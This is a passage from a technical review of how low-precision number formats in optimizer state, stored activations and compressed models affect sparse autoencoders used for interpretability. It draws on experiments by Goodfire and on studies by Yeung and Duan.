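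Running averages are vulnerable to rounding because they change so little per step. Goodfire set $\beta_2$ to 0.999, so $v$ falls by only 0.1% when the gradient is zero. If $v$ is 1.5, the next value should be 1.4985. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.5 and about 1.4922, so ordinary rounding returns 1.5 every time and $v$ never falls. *Stochastic rounding* instead chooses between the two neighbours at random and picks the upper one with probability

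$$\frac{x-x_{\text{down}}}{x_{\text{up}}-x_{\text{down}}}.$$

Here it picks the lower number about 19% of the time, so $v$ falls at the right rate on average.

### Two measurements that disagree

Goodfire trained BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. Each had 32,768 features, with an average of 100 active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. Goodfire excluded special tokens and the first position of each sequence from training, then measured reconstruction error on them. At the start of a sequence, Gemma's activation vectors are 13.7 times as long as ordinary ones. The table gives the error there as a multiple of the full-precision SAE's error.

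| Weights and matrix products | Optimizer averages | Relative error | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 1.00 | 3 |
| fp8 products, tensorwise | at least 16 bits | 0.98 | 1 |
| fp8 products, rowwise | at least 16 bits | 1.03 | 1 |
| fp8 products, rowwise, more precise gradient | at least 16 bits | 1.05 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | fp32 | 0.99 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | bf16 | 1.22 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 |
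| bf16 weights | 8-bit integers | 23.5 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | 4-bit integers | 24.4 | 3 |
| fp8 products, rowwise | 8-bit integers | 30.9 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | fp8 | 65.7 | 3 |

Rounding the weights or the matrix products barely increases the error, while 8-bit averages multiply it by more than 20. The number format matters as well as the number of bits, since 4-bit averages do only slightly worse than 8-bit integer averages and fp8 averages do much worse.

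The same 8-bit SAEs score nearly as well as full-precision ones on a standard probing benchmark. Goodfire scored 72 SAEs on 113 classification tasks, using probes limited to one, two or five features. 8-bit averages lowered the mean AUROC by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the variation between full-precision runs that differed only in random seed (0.0056 and 0.0040). 4-bit averages lowered it by 0.0055 and 0.0082, a drop Goodfire could detect because it was consistent across tasks. On Gemma, Goodfire also tested whether editing features changes the intended attribute, and found no reliable difference between 8-bit and full precision.

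But the benchmark can't resolve small differences. Scores from two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084, three times the drop measured with 8-bit averages on Gemma. The two SAEs were almost the same, with variance explained differing by only 0.0001, so most of the variation in scores must come from fitting the probes. The benchmark did detect a drop of 0.0061 in Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Goodfire says this drop was detectable because Matryoshka SAEs vary less between seeds, although it was also more than twice as large as the drop in ordinary SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs' error on sequence-start tokens was 42.8 times as large as at full precision.

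The two measurements are consistent. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, the first position is only 0.1% of the tokens. On the tokens that the SAEs trained on, variance explained was 80.6% with 8-bit averages and 81.5% in full precision, so unexplained variance rose from 18.5% to 19.4%, a relative increase of about 5%.

### Size and novelty

The SAEs had never trained on sequence-start tokens, so unfamiliarity could have caused the failure. Goodfire tested this with another class of tokens excluded from training, whose vectors are about 0.78 times as long as ordinary ones. All eleven recipes had between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error on these tokens. But every excluded class with long vectors showed the failure with 8-bit averages. The error was 23.5 times as high for Gemma's sequence-start tokens, 27.2 times for its special tokens later in the text and 5.6 times for Qwen's sequence-start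 tokens.

Vector length evidently triggers the failure, at least for tokens that the SAE hasn't seen, and novelty alone doesn't. Goodfire didn't test long vectors that were in the training data, so we don't know whether length is enough by itself. The error also doesn't grow steadily with length, since Qwen's sequence-start vectors are 54.8 times as long as its ordinary ones but had the smallest increase in error.

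Goodfire doesn't explain how coarse averages lead to this failure. They may leave errors in weights that matter only for the excluded tokens. An error of 0.01 in a weight changes a feature's input by 0.01 if the coordinate it multiplies is 1, but by 10 if the coordinate is 1,000. Training wouldn't correct such an error, because it never uses the tokens on which the error is large. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way such errors could arise. If a small $v$ rounds to zero, the next update divides by a number close to zero and can become far too large.

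Stochastic rounding brought every affected class to within 2.2 times the full-precision error, with no extra memory and about 1.6% more time per step. Why it works is also unclear. Goodfire used torchao, PyTorch's library for low-precision training. According to *Add BF16 stochastic rounding option for optimizers* (gau-nernst, 2024), its switch for stochastic rounding applied only to bf16 weights. If this was still true in Goodfire's version, the averages stayed as coarse as before and the gain came from preserving small updates to the weights. But lost weight updates can't be the whole cause of the failure, because the recipe with bf16 weights and bf16 averages had an error of only 1.22, and it used too little memory to have kept a more precise copy of the weights.

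Stochastically rounding the averages doesn't always help either. When Li and colleagues rounded $v$ this way to a 4-bit format that includes zero, training still became unstable. Training stayed stable when they chose between neighbouring values based on each value's effect on the next update.

### Whether excluded tokens matter

For many uses, an SAE doesn't need to reconstruct tokens that its developers deliberately left out of training. Researchers can skip those positions when they look up the passages that activate a feature or train a classifier on the features of ordinary tokens. If they insert reconstructions into the model, they can keep the original activations at those positions.

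The objection fails if reconstructions replace the activations at every token, because later tokens attend to the first one and its reconstruction error affects them too. Skipping tokens also requires knowing which ones have large activations. In some models, massive activations also occur at the first full stop or line break, which a list of special tokens would miss. Goodfire's training data would have included such tokens, so whether 8-bit averages harm their reconstruction is untested.

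### Dictionary width and training length

Settings other than precision also raise the error on sequence-start tokens. Goodfire also trained SAEs at twelve combinations of width and training length, all with bf16 weights and 8-bit averages, and divided each SAE's error on these tokens by its error on ordinary tokens.

| Features | 114M training tokens | 227M | 455M | 909M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 33.4 | 147 |
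| 131,072 | 19.8 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 568 |
| 524,288 | 270 | 304 | 5,508 | 2,286 |

The ratio mostly rises with both width and training length, though the highest value comes from a single run. On the probing benchmark, all twelve scored between 0.775 and 0.792, a range smaller than 0.028, the smallest difference the benchmark can detect.

Full-precision SAEs also get worse on these tokens as they get wider. Their ratio rose from 2.8 with 32,768 features to 17.3 with 131,072. A researcher who compared the 131,072-feature SAE with the 8-bit SAE that scored 14.9 might conclude that 8-bit averages are harmless. Width doesn't explain the 23.5-fold increase, because Goodfire used the same width, number of tokens and seeds for the 8-bit and full-precision SAEs. The twelve SAEs in the table have no full-precision counterparts, so we can't tell from them whether 8-bit averages do more harm as width grows.

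### Sparsity that depends on precision

Low precision caused a different failure in JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. A sparsity penalty raises the thresholds during training, so fewer features stay active. Goodfire trained three versions with the same data and penalty. L0, the average number of active features, was 17.3 in full precision, 69.8 with 8-bit averages, and 86.3 with 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding. The target was 100, so the low-precision versions happened to come closer to it.

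The training loss did not reveal the difference. An SAE with 70 active features normally reconstructs activations better than one with 17, so comparing these versions at the same penalty would favour 8-bit training regardless of how rounding affected the features. Such comparisons need a separate penalty for each precision, chosen so that the measured L0 values match.

Goodfire traced the problem to the running averages for the thresholds. With full-precision averages, a threshold moved by 1.041 times the learning rate per step, compared with 0.0783 times for 8-bit averages. At Goodfire's learning rate of 0.0003, raising a threshold by 0.1 would take about 320 steps with full-precision averages and 4,300 with 8-bit averages, if every step went upwards. In a shorter run, L0 was 19.6 in full precision and 331 with 8-bit averages. With only the thresholds' averages kept in full precision, it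 was 27.1. This tests the explanation directly, but with only one seed.

The precision of the training data can also change an SAE's sparsity. In *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026), JumpReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 activations with the same penalty reached an L0 of 18.6 when the activations were stored in fp32 and 38.2 when they were stored in 4 bits.

### Activations stored in fewer bits

Researchers often save a model's activations to disk before training an SAE, and compression makes these files much smaller. To measure how compression affects the learned features, Yeung retrained a GPT-2 SAE on compressed activations with the same seed and data order. Yeung counted an original feature as recovered if its correlation with some feature in the new SAE was above 0.9. The study mainly used TopK SAEs, whose L0 is fixed.

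Storing the activations in fp16 instead of fp32 reduced feature recovery to 60.6%, but even changing one value in a million by the smallest step that fp32 allows reduced it to 70.5%. Training evidently amplifies almost any difference, so Yeung used a new random seed as the benchmark, which recovered 23.0% of features. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) did not reflect these differences, staying between 13.55% and 13.61% in every storage format that recovered more features than the new seed.

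The simplest 4-bit format recovered only 15.6% of features, fewer than retraining with a new seed did, because it used one scale for each token. If the format has levels from −7 to 7 and a token's largest coordinate is 700, the levels are 100 apart and every coordinate with magnitude below 50 rounds to zero. Standardizing each dimension first raised recovery to 38.0% with files of the same size. In Pythia-1.4B, the simplest format recovered less than 3% of features at both layers tested.

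Goodfire didn't match features between its SAEs. Similar probing scores therefore don't show that 8-bit training learns the same features as full precision.

### Dictionaries applied to compressed models

Many people run language models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, but most released SAEs were trained on the original models. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* (2026) tests whether SAEs trained on the bf16 Gemma 3 models still work on 8-bit and 4-bit versions, using 200,000 tokens of general text. The 4-bit format, NF4, spaces its levels unevenly to suit the usual distribution of weights.

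| Model and layer | FVU, bf16 | FVU, 8-bit | FVU, 4-bit | Change in model loss, 8-bit | Change in model loss, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.38% | +0.55% | +1.99% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 24 | 0.42% | 0.41% | 0.44% | −0.30% | +2.69% |

The study calls FVU essentially flat and concludes that developers may not need a new SAE for every compressed version. In relative terms, 4-bit compression raised FVU by about 9% in the smaller model and 5% in the larger one. The very low FVUs could also hide poor reconstruction outside PC1. If PC1 held 99% of the variance, a total FVU of 0.35% would correspond to a content FVU of about 35%. Whether the error outside PC1 also stays flat under compression is untested.

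Features can change even when FVU stays flat. The study found that compression moved the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the SAE's error on the original model. If every feature had kept its old value, this shift would have been added to the error and roughly doubled FVU or more, unless the two happened to cancel. Since FVU barely rose, the feature values must have moved with the activations. The study didn't compare individual features and lists that comparison as the next step.

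Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, made this comparison on an older model, Gemma-2-2B. Duan ran the original and quantized models on the same text with the same SAE, and counted a feature as intact if its values in the two runs had a correlation above 0.9. The share of intact features was 99.1% with 8-bit weights, 51.3% with 6-bit weights and 12.4% with 4-bit weights. Features with weak activations were the least likely to stay intact. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak activations were intact, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest.

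In both studies, 8-bit compression did little harm, but the 4-bit results are hard to compare. Duan rounded to the nearest level, which raised the model's loss by about 6%, two to three times as much as NF4 did in Gemma 3. Duan's uncompressed model also had a perplexity of 458, or 46 with longer contexts. In Delisle and Tan's runs, the same model had a perplexity of about 20 (a loss of 3.00) on short Wikipedia passages, so something in Duan's set-up probably impaired the model before compression. No one has tested how many individual features survive NF4 compression.
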